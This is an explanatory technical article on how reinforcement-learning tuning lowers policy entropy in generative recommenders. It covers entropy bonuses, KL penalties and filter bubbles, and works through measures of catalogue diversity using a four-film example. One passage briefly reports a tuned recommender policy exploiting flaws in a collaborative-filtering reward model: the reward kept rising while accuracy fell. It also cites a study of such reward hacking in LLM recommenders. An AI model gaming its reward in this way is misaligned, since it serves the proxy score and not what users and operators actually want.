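# Entropy regularisation, diversity collapse and filter bubbles in recommenders tuned by reinforcement learning

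## Recommendation policies, entropy and filter bubbles

A recommender system searches a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and picks the few films, songs, products or news stories that a person will see next. Most recommenders learn by imitating logs of what people watched or bought. Many are now trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the system proposes items, gets a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to propose the ones that scored well. This usually makes the first few recommendations more accurate. It also tends to concentrate the system's probability on fewer items, and the worry is that users then see less and less of the catalogue. A common remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the probability more evenly.

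### A recommender as a policy

Ana has just watched *Alien* and *Blade Runner*, and a streaming service has four films left to offer her: *Arrival*, *Solaris*, *Heat* and *Paddington*. The recommender gives each film a probability of coming up next given her history, say 0.7 for *Arrival* and 0.1 for each of the others. The policy is the rule that produces these probabilities, and π(i | x) is the probability of item i given history x. A user who has just watched *Toy Story* has a different x and gets different probabilities from the same policy. The service can choose what to recommend by drawing films at random according to their probabilities, or by sorting the films by probability and showing the top of the list.

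The same description also applies to very large catalogues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube recommender whose policy covers about a million videos. The system condenses a user's watch history into a list of numbers s, holds another list v for each video, and makes the video's probability proportional to exp(s·v / T), so videos that match the history more closely get a higher probability. The constant T is the temperature, and lowering it concentrates probability on the best matches. This policy was only one component of YouTube's recommender.

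A newer design, generative recommendation, generates an item's identifier one code at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. The codes make up the item's semantic ID, which Rajput, Mehta and colleagues introduced to recommenders in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). They convert the item's text, such as its title and category, into a vector and record the number of the nearest entry in a first codebook. They then subtract that entry from the vector, find the entry nearest to the remainder in a second codebook, and repeat with a third. The first code therefore captures something broad and the later ones refine it, so an item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32). If two items end up with the same codes, an extra number tells them apart.

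Three codebooks of 256 entries each allow about 16.8 million IDs, but the model chooses among only 256 codes at a time. An item's probability is the product of its code probabilities. If the model gives *Solaris*'s first code 0.5, its second 0.6 and its third 0.8, the film's probability is 0.24. Since most code combinations belong to no item, the software masks the invalid ones during generation. It usually builds the list with a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sequences at each step and returns approximately the highest-scoring items. Related films share their leading codes, so a training step that makes a first code more likely for Ana tends to raise the probability of every film that begins with it.

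### How tuning proceeds

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*) call two-stage training standard practice for generative recommenders and list systems at Taobao, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou that use it. The first stage trains the model on logged user histories to raise the probability of the item each user chose next. The resulting model is the supervised start. This stage doesn't label any item as wrong, although raising one item's probability necessarily lowers the total probability of the others.

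The second stage trains that model further with either reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. The most common reinforcement-learning method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of items from the policy for each history and compares them with one another. The main alternative, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected items without sampling from the policy. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version of the whole sequence, built on Amazon product reviews. It uses supervised training until the loss on held-out data stops improving, then two passes of GRPO with sixteen candidates per history.

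Each candidate gets a reward, a number meant to express how good the recommendation was. The update depends on each item's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, usually the group's average. Suppose the policy proposes all four films to Ana, and the log shows that she watched *Solaris* next. With a reward of 1 for the logged film and 0 for anything else, the average is 0.25, so *Solaris* has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into about 1.7 and −0.6.) Training then makes *Solaris* more likely and the rest less likely. *Arrival* becomes less likely along with *Paddington*, even though Ana might have enjoyed *Arrival* as much as *Solaris*. The log records only the film she watched next, so the reward doesn't reflect whether she would also have enjoyed the others.

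A reward taken from the log is also sparse. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, a group that misses the logged item gives no reward signal, and at the start of tuning the group contained that item for only 37% of training histories on a dataset of office products and 11% on one of sports goods. Kong and colleagues make the reward more detailed by penalising wrong candidates, more heavily the higher the model had ranked them. They also tried a collaborative-filtering reward, a score from a separate model that has learned patterns in many users' behaviour, but recommendation accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to the policy exploiting flaws in the score. Scoring models are still used, however. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues, several of them at the video platform Kuaishou, take every reward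 from a frozen scoring model, and they acknowledge that such a model is an imperfect stand-in for what users want.

### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are for one user:

H(π) = −Σ π(i | x) log π(i | x), summed over all items i.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For Ana's four films:

| Policy | *Arrival* | *Solaris* | *Heat* | *Paddington* | Entropy (nats) |
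|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Skewed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform row has an entropy of log 4, the highest possible with four items. In the skewed row, *Arrival* contributes 0.25 and each of the other films 0.23. In the certain row, the only film with any probability contributes 1 × log 1, which is zero. The entropy of a whole recommender is normally an average over many users, as Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster define it in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (2022). They take low entropy to mean, in practice, that the system favours certain items and avoids others.

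Entropy depends only on the probabilities a policy assigns to items, not on what the items are. A policy split evenly between *Arrival* and *Solaris*, two slow films about contact with alien minds, therefore has the same entropy as one split evenly between *Arrival* and *Paddington*.

### The objective, with and without an entropy bonus

Plain reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. For a single recommendation, where r(x, i) is the reward for showing item i after history x, the quantity to maximise is

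J(π) = Σ π(i | x) r(x, i), averaged over users.

Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general version, which adds up rewards over many steps, and the modified objective that also pays for uncertainty. In the one-step case the modified objective is

J_ent(π) = Σ π(i | x) r(x, i) + α H(π), again averaged over users.

The added term is the entropy bonus, and its weight is α, a positive number. (Many authors call α the temperature too, though it is a setting of the training objective and T is a setting of the policy.) Suppose *Arrival* would earn a reward of 1.0 from Ana and *Solaris* 0.9. Without the bonus, always recommending *Arrival* scores 1.0, which beats the 0.95 from an even split between the two films. But the even split has an entropy of 0.69, so with α at 0.1 it scores 1.02, while always recommending *Arrival* still scores 1.0. The even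 split gives Ana some variety, but half the time it recommends a slightly worse film.

The same term is often called an "entropy penalty", which sounds like the opposite but means a penalty on low entropy. Training software generally minimises a loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed, so +αH becomes −αH, or αΣ π log π. This quantity is zero for a deterministic policy and negative for every other, so the deterministic policy gets the highest loss from this term. Readers who meet either name in a paper or configuration file should check the sign.

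Many training objectives also contain a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the supervised policy that training starts from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π / π_ref), times a weight. With a uniform reference, it is equivalent to an entropy bonus, but with a skewed reference it can penalise spreading out more than collapsing onto the existing favourite. For example, if the reference is the skewed policy in the table, the divergence is 0.43 nats for the uniform policy but only 0.36 for a policy that puts all its probability on *Arrival*. The weight is also often small. Chen and colleagues report a value of 0.001 in the published semantic-ID systems that keep the term.

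### Filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" with his 2011 book of that name, and described the bubble in an interview with The Marginalian (*The Filter Bubble*, 2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". He complained that Netflix's algorithm favoured a film that a user would rate four over one that the user was equally likely to rate five or one. Any policy that maximises the average rating makes the same choice, because the second film's ratings average three.

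Pariser's description was loose enough for researchers to interpret it in different ways. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) coded forty empirical studies and found that they used the term for different phenomena. Some studies examined what the algorithm showed, others what users clicked or consumed, and others what users came to prefer. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) treats "information cocoon" and "echo chamber" as near-synonyms of "filter bubble", although an echo chamber more often means a group of like-minded people who have chosen to associate with one another.

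For someone who has to keep a recommender diverse, the most workable definition of a filter bubble is a narrowing of exposure (what a user is shown) over time, caused by feedback between the recommendations and the user's responses. This is close to Leysen and colleagues' definition, "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time", which Stray, Thorburn and Bengani quote in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023). The feedback can start without any change in the user's taste. If a service shows Ana mostly science fiction, most of what she can click on is science fiction. The next round of training learns from her logged clicks, and the following month's lists lean further the same way. Stray and colleagues object that a narrower feed is of little interest unless it changes what people think, which is a fair point about harm.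 But by their own account the algorithm determines only how engagement affects what is shown, so exposure is the place to look for an effect of tuning.

### Certain policies, narrow lists and shrinking exposure

A policy's entropy can fall sharply without changing what users see. Suppose the temperature falls, so that the probability of *Arrival* rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and those of the other films shrink in proportion. The films keep their order, so a service that sorts by probability shows the same list as before. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own measurements. On the office-products dataset, tuning cut average item entropy from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, roughly the difference between 400 equally likely items and 22. Sharpening alone would have left every ranked list unchanged, but 22% of the items that users chose next and that the supervised starting policy had ranked in its top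 500 were no longer there after tuning. That loss came from reordering, which can't be detected from the entropy figure alone. If a service samples items from the policy instead of sorting them, a fall in entropy leads directly to more repetition.

The reverse also happens. A policy spread evenly over 400 space operas has high entropy, and every list it yields is narrow.

A narrow list is not enough to show a filter bubble, because the user's exposure may not be shrinking. If Ana has been shown ten science-fiction films every evening for three years, her lists are narrow but her exposure is not shrinking. If her lists are all science fiction in March, all westerns in April and all comedies in May, each is narrow but her exposure over the spring is broad. Only a record of the same user over months can distinguish these cases from a real decline. Even that record covers only one person, so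 it cannot show how much users differ from one another. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization* (2024) distinguishes diversity within a user's consumption from diversity between users. One can be high while the other is low; for example, every user might get the same wide-ranging list.

### From tuning to filter bubbles

The case for an entropy bonus as a cure for filter bubbles is a chain of four claims.

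1. Tuning lowers policy entropy.
2. Low policy entropy narrows the lists that users see.
3. Narrow lists deepen users' filter bubbles.
4. An entropy bonus reverses this.

Researchers can test whether tuning lowers entropy by measuring it before and after, and it fell on the office-products data. Whether lower entropy narrows lists depends on how the service turns probabilities into recommendations, and on whether tuning reorders the items as well as sharpening the policy. There is less evidence that narrower lists lead to filter bubbles, which also depends on how people respond. Stray and colleagues found support for each part of the feedback loop separately, though the effects were often small or varied with context. They found no study that had measured the whole loop in a real recommender.

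The claim about the bonus is subject to all of these uncertainties, because the bonus directly affects only entropy. If it flattens Ana's probabilities but leaves the films in the same order, a service that sorts by probability will still show her *Arrival*, even though the entropy it reports is higher.

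## Measuring entropy and diversity separately

Anyone tuning a recommender needs to measure both the policy and what users see. Published work often includes only the first kind of measurement. Zheng and colleagues, for example, plot policy entropy during tuning to see whether a policy becomes over-confident too early, and acknowledge that their experiments don't evaluate diversity. Both kinds need a baseline from the supervised model before reinforcement learning begins, because their absolute values depend on the catalogue, the length of the lists and the number of test users.

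### Entropy per code and entropy per item

Training software written for language models reports entropy per token, a token being the word or fragment that the model generates at each step. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) gives the usual definition: take the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in a sampled response, then average over positions and responses. In a generative recommender the tokens are codes, so the same software reports entropy per code. A user sees items, though, and the entropy of an item with three codes is a sum:

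H(item | x) = H(c₁ | x) + H(c₂ | x, c₁) + H(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂).

Each conditional entropy is an average over the earlier codes, weighted by how often the policy generates them. The identity holds because the logarithm turns the product of code probabilities into a sum.

Suppose Ana's four films have two codes each, and *Arrival* and *Solaris* share their first code. Under the skewed policy (0.7 for *Arrival*, 0.1 for each other film), the first code has probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.64 nats. After the shared code, the policy picks *Arrival* with probability 0.875 and *Solaris* with 0.125. That choice has an entropy of 0.38 nats but arises only 80% of the time, so it adds 0.30 nats. The other first codes each lead to a single film, so their second codes add nothing. The total is 0.94 nats, the same as the entropy computed directly from the four films, while the average per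 code is 0.47 nats.

If every item has the same number of codes and the codes come from the policy itself, the per-code average is the item entropy divided by that number. The average means something different when the codes come from logged items. *Structure-Aligned History Learning with Subspace-Structured Semantic IDs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) computes entropy along a user's real history and treats it as a measure of how hard each next item is to predict.

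The per-token average is even less useful for a model that writes out reasoning before it recommends, because the reasoning has far more tokens than the semantic ID. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports both the average entropy per token and the entropy of the final answers for a language model trained on mathematics with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The entropy of the final answers was 1.64 on one benchmark and 4.88 on another, but the average entropy per token was lower on the second, at 0.065 compared with 0.087.

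A fall in token entropy is hard to compare with a fall in item entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Those figures are not on the same scale as the item entropies that Chen and colleagues measured on office products. The guide's advice to log entropy from the first step still applies to recommenders.

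### Masking and estimation

Only about 0.02% of the possible code sequences lead to one of the 3,459 items in the office-products catalogue. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes how software usually masks the rest, by storing the valid IDs as a prefix tree and, at each step, setting the log-probability of any code that leads out of the tree to minus infinity. *ZeroGR* (2026) points out that rewarding valid output during reinforcement learning makes invalid IDs rarer without ruling them out, so it does not replace masking.

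The entropy calculation needs the same mask, followed by renormalisation, which divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores items in this way. Without the mask, entropy can fall even when the recommendations stay the same. For example, a policy might give two valid codes a probability of 0.25 each and spread the other 0.5 evenly over fifty invalid ones, for a raw entropy of 3.0 nats. If training then moves the invalid codes' probability equally to the two valid ones, raw entropy drops to 0.69, while masked entropy stays at 0.69 and users see no difference. The mask also has to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Services often use it to hide old or unavailable items too, and changing which items are hidden changes the entropy.

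Chen and colleagues avoid sampling error by expanding the whole prefix tree and scoring every item for every test user. This is practical for a few thousand items. For a larger catalogue, averaging −log π(i | x) over items drawn from the masked policy gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy.

Counting how often each item appears in a small sample gives a poor estimate of a policy's entropy. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) estimates the entropy of mathematical answers from 32 responses, but an estimate from 32 draws cannot exceed log 32, or 3.5 nats, and the office-products policy had an entropy of 6.0 nats before tuning. The groups that GRPO generates during training are even less suitable, because in Chen and colleagues' set-up each group contains sixteen distinct items by construction. A frequency count would therefore give log 16, or 2.8 nats, at every step, however certain the policy had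 become.

### Pooling the recommendations of all users

Even an exact per-user entropy can't show whether different users get different items. For that, let π(i | u) be the probability of item i for user u, and let P(i) be the average of π(i | u) over all users. P describes a recommendation to a user picked at random. For any user and item,

−log P(i) = −log π(i | u) + log [π(i | u) / P(i)].

Multiply both sides by π(i | u), sum over items and average over users. The left side becomes the entropy of P, because averaging π(i | u) over users gives P(i). The first term on the right becomes the average per-user entropy. The last becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each user's policy from the pooled one, which is the mutual information between user and item. Hence

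pooled entropy = average per-user entropy + mutual information.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the user reduces uncertainty about the item. It is zero when everyone has the same probabilities, so it measures personalisation. Take four users (Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan) and the same four films, with entropy in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats:

| Recommendations | Average per-user entropy | Mutual information | Pooled entropy |
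|---|---|---|---|
| Each user always gets their own film | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben get either of two films, Carla and Dan either of the other two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone gets a random film | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone always gets the same film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A recommender that picks a random film for every user has maximum policy entropy and no personalisation. One that assigns each user their own film has minimum entropy, yet every film reaches an equal share of the audience. Entropy is also at its minimum when everybody is shown *Arrival*, so per-user entropy alone can't distinguish full personalisation from showing everyone the same film. The fall in entropy on office products could therefore mean that tuning learned each user's taste more precisely, or that it pushed everyone towards the same favourites.

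The identity also limits what raising per-user entropy can achieve. Pooled entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of items. Once it reaches that ceiling, as with the 2 bits above, any further rise in per-user entropy must reduce personalisation. Designers of item codes already use the distinction between individual and pooled entropy. The loss described in *TopoGR* (2026) encourages a confident code assignment for each item (low individual entropy) but a diverse spread of codes over the batch (high pooled entropy).

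These quantities should come from the policy's probabilities, not from a log of single recommendations. If the log holds one film per user, each user's observed entropy is zero, so all the pooled entropy looks like personalisation, even if the service recommends films at random.

If a service always shows each user the same sorted top ten, the calculation can use the lists themselves. Weighting the ten positions equally fixes every user's entropy at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so any fall in the pooled entropy means that users' lists have become more alike.

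### Measures of exposure

Pooled entropy compresses a lot into one number, and most researchers use simpler counts. Below, L(u) is the list that user u sees, e(i) is the number of users whose list contains item i, and N is the number of items in the catalogue.

**Distinct first-ranked items** is the number of different items that occupy the top position for at least one user:

D = |{top item of L(u), over all users u}|.

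*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses D as its main measure and defines exposure collapse as a fall in D of at least 30% from the supervised start. D counts only items in the top position and doesn't measure how unevenly users are distributed across them. For example, a service that recommends the same film to 99% of its users and spreads the rest across 500 other films has a D of 501. Since D can't exceed the number of test users, two values are comparable only if they come from the same users.

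**Coverage** is the share of the catalogue that appears in anyone's list:

coverage = |union of all L(u)| / N.

Coverage counts an item shown to one person as much as an item shown to everyone. Coverage and D can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a collaborative-filtering reward, the coverage of its top-ten lists rose from 29% to 34%, while the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 841 to 648.

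**The Gini coefficient** measures how unequally exposure is divided among items. With ē as the average of e(i),

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |e(i) − e(j)| / (2N² ē).

G is 0 when every item reaches the same number of users and 1 − 1/N when a single item gets all the exposure. The sums must include items that nobody saw. If all four users get only *Arrival*, the exposures are 4, 0, 0 and 0 and G is 0.75, but leaving out the unseen films would give 0, falsely indicating perfect equality. In a large catalogue G is close to 1 before tuning begins. It was between 0.91 and 0.98 at Li and colleagues' supervised starting points, so a change in the second decimal place can matter. G does not measure which users get which items, so it is also 0 if everyone receives the same list of all four films.

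**Category entropy** describes the variety within one user's list. If p(c) is the share of L(u) in category c,

E(u) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), averaged over users.

Unlike policy entropy, category entropy takes account of what the items are. A list of *Arrival* and *Solaris* scores 0 if both count as science fiction, and a list of *Arrival* and *Paddington* scores 0.69 nats. The result depends on the category scheme. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses office-products data with 5 categories at the coarsest level and 152 at the finest. A service that shows everyone the same varied list also gets the highest score.

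**Overlap between users** catches that failure. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items they contain between them:

J(u, v) = |L(u) ∩ L(v)| / |L(u) ∪ L(v)|, averaged over pairs of users.

Two lists of ten with five items in common have a similarity of 0.33, because they share 5 of 15 distinct items. Overlap misses near-substitutes, so if every user gets different space operas, the overlap is zero even though the recommendations are similar. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users (about 188 million pairs for the 19,412 users in Yang and colleagues' toy dataset), so it is often more practical to sample pairs at random.

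**Code entropy by layer** applies the category formula to semantic IDs. With pₙ(c) as the share of items in L(u) whose nth code is c,

Hₙ(u) = −Σ pₙ(c) log pₙ(c), averaged over users.

Yang and colleagues track the relative drop in each layer over successive rounds of a simulation with retraining. A large drop in the first layer suggests that lists cover fewer regions of the catalogue, while a drop only in the last layer suggests that they include fewer variants within each region. They point out that the codes can narrow while category measures stay stable, or the reverse, because learned codes need not match the shop's own categories.

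Unlike the conditional entropies in the item formula, these layer entropies describe lists rather than the policy. They also ignore which codes came earlier, so their sum is usually larger than the entropy of the items in the list. A per-user average doesn't show whether all users' lists contain the same few codes. Yang and colleagues check this separately by adding up the share of all exposure that goes to the most frequent codes in each layer.

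### Collapses hidden by a single measure

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from image generation in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*. Their models turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. At each step, the model predicts a mean and the software adds Gaussian noise whose variance follows a preset schedule. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its variance, not its mean. Tuning changes only the mean, so policy entropy stays constant however the pictures change.

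Tan and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts, before and after tuning the FLUX.dev model with a version of GRPO, and found that the images became more alike after tuning. The average distance between images, in the feature space of an image-recognition network called DINO, fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains, fell from 5.1 to 2.8. Tuning with an ordinary entropy bonus gave scores of 0.53 and 2.7, no better than tuning without it.

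Their alternative, perceptual entropy, passes the intermediate images through a frozen image encoder and measures how spread out the encodings are. With a strong bonus for this quantity, the Vendi score rose to 6.4, higher than before tuning. The reward model's average score was 0.235, compared with 0.226 before tuning and 0.243 after plain tuning. Perceptual entropy is not strictly the entropy of the images, because the calculation omits a correction for how the encoder stretches and compresses space. A semantic-ID recommender has no preset noise schedule, so its policy entropy can fall and usually does.

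Diffusion recommenders turn random noise into a vector representing the next item and rank the catalogue against it, so repeated runs for the same user could in principle give different lists. *When Diffusion Recommenders Stop Sampling* (Castres Saint Martin, Rakotomamonjy and Gallinari, 2026) tested several such models on Amazon's industrial and scientific products, running each ten times per user history. It compared the top-ten lists using one minus the Jaccard similarity, and the vectors using two measures. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the draws spread over, up to nine for ten draws. The variance ratio is the share of all variation that comes from redrawing rather than from differences between histories.

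In a model called DiffuRec, 98% of the top ten stayed the same from one draw to the next. Its participation ratio of 5.0, taken alone, suggests healthy variety because the draws varied in several directions, but its variance ratio of 0.00005 shows that they varied very little. Another model, DreamRec, had a variance ratio more than a thousand times larger, yet its lists changed just as little. Only comparing the lists themselves revealed both failures.

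Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues trace the collapse to supervised training choices, and ablations of their model, DARTS, support this. Updating the item vectors together with the diffusion model, instead of freezing them, cut the variance ratio from 0.30 to 0.024. DARTS had a list dissimilarity of 0.30, compared with 0.02 for DiffuRec, and was slightly more accurate. Averaging four of its draws improved NDCG@10 by 3.2%, which is some evidence that the variation was useful, though data with only one next item per user can't confirm this.

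### What to log

All the measurements below should use the same users, mask, temperature and list length. The log should also include accuracy, because a policy that recommends at random does well on most diversity measures. Hit rates should be measured down to the depth that the service uses. On office products, for example, Chen and colleagues found that tuning raised the hit rate in the top ten from 16.0% to 16.4% but cut it in the top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%.

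| When | What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start, then every few steps | Masked item entropy per user, split by code | A policy becoming more certain, and at which code |
| Supervised start, then every checkpoint | Pooled entropy and mutual information | Users' policies becoming alike |
| Same | Distinct first-ranked items, coverage, Gini coefficient | Items losing exposure across the catalogue |
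| Same | Category entropy and code entropy by layer | Individual lists narrowing |
| Same | Overlap between users' lists | Different users seeing the same items |
| Same, if the service samples | Overlap between repeated draws for one user | Sampling that no longer changes the list |
| Same | HR@10, NDCG@10 and hit rates at greater depth | Accuracy lost or gained along with diversity |

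## Why policy-gradient training lowers entropy

Supervised training teaches a recommender to match the distribution of users' choices, while reinforcement learning teaches it to maximise a reward. That difference alone can lower entropy. Suppose that 60% of people with Ana's history go on to watch *Arrival* and 40% watch *Solaris*. Supervised training pushes the policy towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward is 1 for recommending the film that the user chose and 0 otherwise, those probabilities give an average reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always recommending *Arrival* gives 0.6. The best policy under this reward therefore has zero entropy and never recommends *Solaris*, even to the 40% of users who would choose it.

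Training can also lower entropy further than the reward requires, or before the policy has tried enough items, because of how policy-gradient methods change the probabilities. These methods adjust the policy directly to raise its expected reward.

### REINFORCE and GRPO step by step

A recommender usually computes a score for each item, called a logit and written z, and makes the item's probability proportional to exp(z). This conversion is the softmax. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, repeats three steps:

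1. Draw an item a from the policy for a user's history.
2. Observe the reward and subtract a baseline to get the advantage A.
3. Move the logit of every item j by Δz(j) = ηA(1[j = a] − π(j)), where η is the step size and 1[j = a] is 1 for the drawn item and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the policy now recommends *Arrival* to Ana with probability 0.6, *Solaris* with 0.2, and *Heat* and *Paddington* with 0.1 each. If it draws *Solaris* and the advantage is 1, the four logits change by −0.6η, +0.8η, −0.1η and −0.1η. If the advantage is −1, the signs reverse, so penalising *Solaris* raises *Arrival*'s logit by 0.6η and *Paddington*'s by only 0.1η. Most of the probability that a penalised item loses goes to the item that was already most likely.

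Averaged over all possible draws, the movement is

Δz(j) = ηπ(j)(A(j) − Ā),

where Ā is the policy's average advantage. The factor π(j) appears because the policy draws likely items more often and so updates them more often.

GRPO works with groups of candidates and usually makes several updates from each group:

1. Save a frozen copy of the policy, π_old, and use it to generate G candidates for a history.
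2. Score the candidates and standardise the rewards: Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
3. For each code in each candidate, compute the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the frozen copy.
4. Adjust the model to increase the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â) over all codes and candidates, less a KL penalty if there is one.
5. After one or more such updates, replace the frozen copy and start again.

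All the codes of an item share its advantage. Zheng and colleagues generate 32 candidates and give a reward of 1 to the five that their scoring model ranks highest, so those five have an advantage of 2.3 and the others have −0.43. If only one candidate in sixteen earns a reward, it has an advantage of 3.9 and the others have −0.26.

The clip function limits how far one group can move the policy. With the usual ε of 0.2, a rewarded code stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20%, and a penalised code stops once its probability has shrunk by 20%. On the first update every ratio is 1, so GRPO's gradient has the same form as REINFORCE's.

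### The change in entropy from one update

The algebra is simplest for an idealised update that multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(i)) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π′(i) = π(i) exp(ηA(i)) / Σ π(k) exp(ηA(k)).

This is the same as adding ηA(i) to each logit. For small η, the probability of item i changes by ηπ(i)(A(i) − Ā). The derivative of −π log π is −(log π + 1), so the entropy changes by

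ΔH ≈ −η Σ π(i)(A(i) − Ā)(log π(i) + 1).

The changes in probability add up to zero, so the +1 drops out. What remains is a covariance in which each item counts in proportion to its probability:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A).

Entropy falls when likely items tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises when the reverse is true. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the same rule of thumb for language models trained with a reward of 0 or 1 for each response.

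For any small change in the logits, ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz). Substituting the average REINFORCE update gives the version for ordinary logit gradients:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π(A − Ā)).

The extra factor of π makes this update different in practice. The table below applies both updates once to Ana's probabilities, with η = 1.

| Films with a reward of 1 | Update | *Arrival* | *Solaris* | *Heat* | *Paddington* | Entropy (nats) |
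|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | – | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.089 |
| *Arrival* and *Solaris* | Multiplicative | 0.687 | 0.229 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.862 |
| *Arrival* and *Solaris* | Ordinary gradient | 0.633 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 1.031 |
| *Paddington* | Multiplicative | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.232 | 1.193 |
| *Paddington* | Ordinary gradient | 0.583 | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 1.117 |

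When *Arrival* and *Solaris* are equally good, the average reward is 0.8, so their advantages are each 0.2 and the other two films' are −0.8. The covariance is 0.243, close to the actual entropy fall of 0.227 under the multiplicative update. *Arrival* stays three times as likely as *Solaris* because the update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

The ordinary gradient changes that ratio. It raises *Arrival*'s logit by 0.12 and *Solaris*'s by only 0.04, which is less than the policy-weighted average of 0.064. *Solaris* therefore loses probability even though it is as good as *Arrival* and better than the other two films. The gap widens with every further step. Repeated indefinitely, the multiplicative update leaves *Arrival* at 0.75, *Solaris* at 0.25 and the entropy at 0.56 nats. The ordinary gradient, in small steps, eventually moves all the probability to *Arrival*, which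 reduces the entropy to zero but earns no more reward than the multiplicative update's final policy. Progress is very slow once *Heat* and *Paddington* have almost disappeared.

If only *Paddington* earns a reward, the covariance is −0.121 and entropy rises, because probability moves from a favourite to a rare item. Under the multiplicative update, entropy peaks at 1.20 nats when *Paddington* reaches a probability of 0.30, then falls towards zero as *Paddington* becomes the new favourite. A rise in entropy early in tuning therefore doesn't mean that the policy will stay spread out.

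### Covariance and accuracy in reasoning models

The main test of the covariance result comes from language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using GRPO and related methods without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The measured covariance matched the changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training. Entropy fell steeply at first and then declined towards zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

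Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve fitted the relationship between validation accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted separately for each model and dataset. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is effectively choosing at each step, so accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. At zero entropy the curve reaches its ceiling, b − a. According to a blog summary of the same title (2025), coefficients fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. Cui and colleagues conclude that these models trade entropy for reward and stop improving when it runs out. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates to the tokens with the highest covariance.

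A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve anyway. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the causal claim by training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model while adjusting an entropy bonus to keep its entropy near the starting level. With the bonus, the model averaged 45.4% on mathematics tests with an entropy of 0.31. Plain GRPO reached 45.0% with an entropy of 0.018, so the model could learn mathematics just as well without the loss of entropy. On coding and instruction-following tests, which the training data didn't cover, the model with the bonus did worse, averaging 18.0% compared with 21.1% for plain GRPO.

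Jin and colleagues also trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. The first finished with an entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.88. Their explanation is that a model mostly samples its likely tokens, so rewards mostly make those tokens likelier and penalties mostly make them less likely.

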